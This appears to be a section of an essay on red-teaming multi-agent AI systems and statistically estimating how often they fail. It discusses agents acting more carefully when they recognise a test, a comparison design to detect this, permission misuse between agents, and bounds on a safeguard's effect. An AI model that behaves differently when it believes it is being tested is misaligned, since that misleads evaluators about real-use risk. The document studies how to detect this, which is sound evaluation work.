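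Recognising the test can also act as a common cause in a group of agents built on one model. If it makes every copy more careful, all the agents may reject a bad instruction that they would accept in real use. Every run shares this cause, so extra runs add little. A red team can look for the effect by planting the same fault in two versions of the system, one with obvious signs of a test and one based closely on recorded work. If agents accept the fault more often in the second version, the first probably gives too low an estimate of R. If the rates are equal, the agents may have ignored the signs or recognised both versions as tests.

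### When finding a failure is enough

Many red teamers would say that their job is to find failures, and that someone else can estimate how often they occur. Reid and colleagues give a good reason for dividing the work this way. A rare failure may never appear in ordinary runs, so deliberately stressing the system is a better way to look for it.

A red-team result showing that a failure is possible is enough to act on when the decision doesn't depend on how often the failure would happen. If a red team finds that a wholesaler's supplier agent can use the payment agent's login, the company should change the permissions. The change takes a few minutes, so the company doesn't need to know how often an attacker would have found the weakness. The same applies when the harm would be irreversible and the company has decided not to accept any risk of it.

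The reply fails when a company uses a clean result as a reason to deploy. If a red team chose its 300 attempts for their chance of success, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the attempts are not a random sample of real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that people searching for failures can miss them by looking in the wrong place. They can also find failures that are too rare to come up in practice, and a company with a limited budget might then fix those before more common ones.

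Rates also matter when a safeguard has drawbacks. The wholesaler's check on unusual orders reduced harmful payments from 14 in 20 runs to 2 in 20, an observed reduction of 86%. *R-BED* recommends a more cautious comparison, between the upper bound on the failure rate with the safeguard and the lower bound without it. These are about 28% and 49%, so the evidence supports a reduction of at least two-fifths. That may still justify delaying a few large orders, but the company should not assume the check has almost eliminated the problem.

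Once a red team has found a failure, the company can count how often it occurs in a random sample of real work. The same sample can give some idea of what the red team missed. If six kinds of failure each occur only once in 300 randomly chosen jobs, the chance that the next job reveals a new kind is roughly 6/300, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that holds even if the tester checks the results after every job and stops at any point.
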